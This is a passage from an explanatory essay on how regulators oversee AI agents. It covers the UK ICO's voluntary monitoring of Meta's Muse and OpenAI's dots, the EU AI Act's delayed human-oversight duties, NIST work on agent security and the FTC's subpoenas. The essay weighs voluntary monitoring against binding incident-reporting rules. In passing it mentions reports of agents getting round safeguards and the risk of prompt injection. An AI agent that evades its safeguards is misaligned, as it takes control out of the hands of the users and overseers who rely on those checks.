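Customers can check an agent's work, but they can't inspect the provider's servers or find out how often its agents fail for others. In the UK, part of the job of checking providers falls to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). On October 8 it announced that ten large developers, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, had changed how they handle personal data or promised to. It had also contacted several developers after reports that agents were getting round safeguards. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said autonomy doesn't excuse poor compliance.

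Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme when Muse reached the UK on November 24. According to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), the scheme will let the regulator examine the technology, the user experience and feedback as the product develops. Paul Arnold, the ICO's chief executive, said the regulator had told Meta before the launch that users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. Including the wider public is important for people such as Priya, who have no account or settings.

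On December 2, the ICO announced that OpenAI had agreed to a similar scheme for dots. The wording was almost the same as for Muse, according to KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots* (2026).

In its Muse statement, the ICO doesn't specify what Meta must report, how often or for how long, whether anyone outside the ICO will see the results, or what happens if Meta stops cooperating. Users therefore can't treat the scheme as a safety certificate. The monitoring is voluntary, but data-protection law still binds both companies. The ICO can demand information and fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

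An agent that shops and pays raises more than privacy questions, so other UK regulators are involved. Faisal (2026), in *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day*, reports that the competition and financial regulators also issued statements on launch day warning that consumer and financial rules apply to agents.

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight, but only for "high-risk" systems. Makers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them, and organisations that use them must assign competent people to oversee them. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act, which include hiring, evaluating employees and assessing people's credit.

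Entering supplier invoices isn't on the list, so the bookkeeper's agent would probably fall outside these duties even after they take effect. The duties could apply if her employer had the same agent assess her work from its recordings. The Act classifies agents by their use rather than by how much they can do, so an agent that can empty a company's bank account may not be high-risk, even though a system that only ranks job applicants may be.

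US authorities have so far relied on voluntary standards and general consumer law. In January 2026, NIST asked for evidence on how to secure agents, including against prompt injection, and in February it launched an initiative on agent standards. It is also studying how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are authorised to do, which is close to what Amazon wanted from Perplexity. Customers can require suppliers to follow NIST's voluntary guidance by writing it into their contracts.

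The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a law specific to AI agents. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Those subjects could include failures by agents, but the inquiry isn't specifically about agents.

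Customers can also sue. *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) reports a case about whether a Comet setting that controls access to browsing history works. A lawsuit can force a company to disclose internal records that its settings page doesn't show, though usually long after the data has gone.

### Binding rules or voluntary monitoring

Voluntary monitoring is faster than making binding rules. OpenAI's cloud browser went from refusing all passwords to using saved logins in little more than three months, so a detailed rule written in the spring would already have been out of date. The delay to the AI Act's oversight duties shows that binding rules can arrive after the products they might have covered. A regulator that watches the products in use can learn which failures are common before it writes rules. A company may also be more open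 about a fault if reporting it doesn't immediately lead to a fine.

The case for binding rules is that Meta and OpenAI can weigh the cost of monitoring against its benefit to themselves, while Priya and the plumber bear the risk and had no part in that decision. A company that reports its failures candidly may also look worse than a competitor that reports nothing. If all providers had to count the same incidents in the same way, customers could compare providers, and no provider could stop reporting when its results became embarrassing.

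The ICO appears to be using the first approach to prepare for the second. In its call for evidence on agents, which closed on November 20, it asked about security, logging and who counts as the controller. The answers will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026). Gathering evidence first is reasonable for technical rules, since nobody yet knows the best design for an action reviewer. That uncertainty is a weaker reason to delay a duty to report serious incidents, which wouldn't prescribe any design and would supply the evidence needed for the code. In the meantime, the ICO could make the two voluntary schemes more useful by publishing their terms and a summary of its findings.
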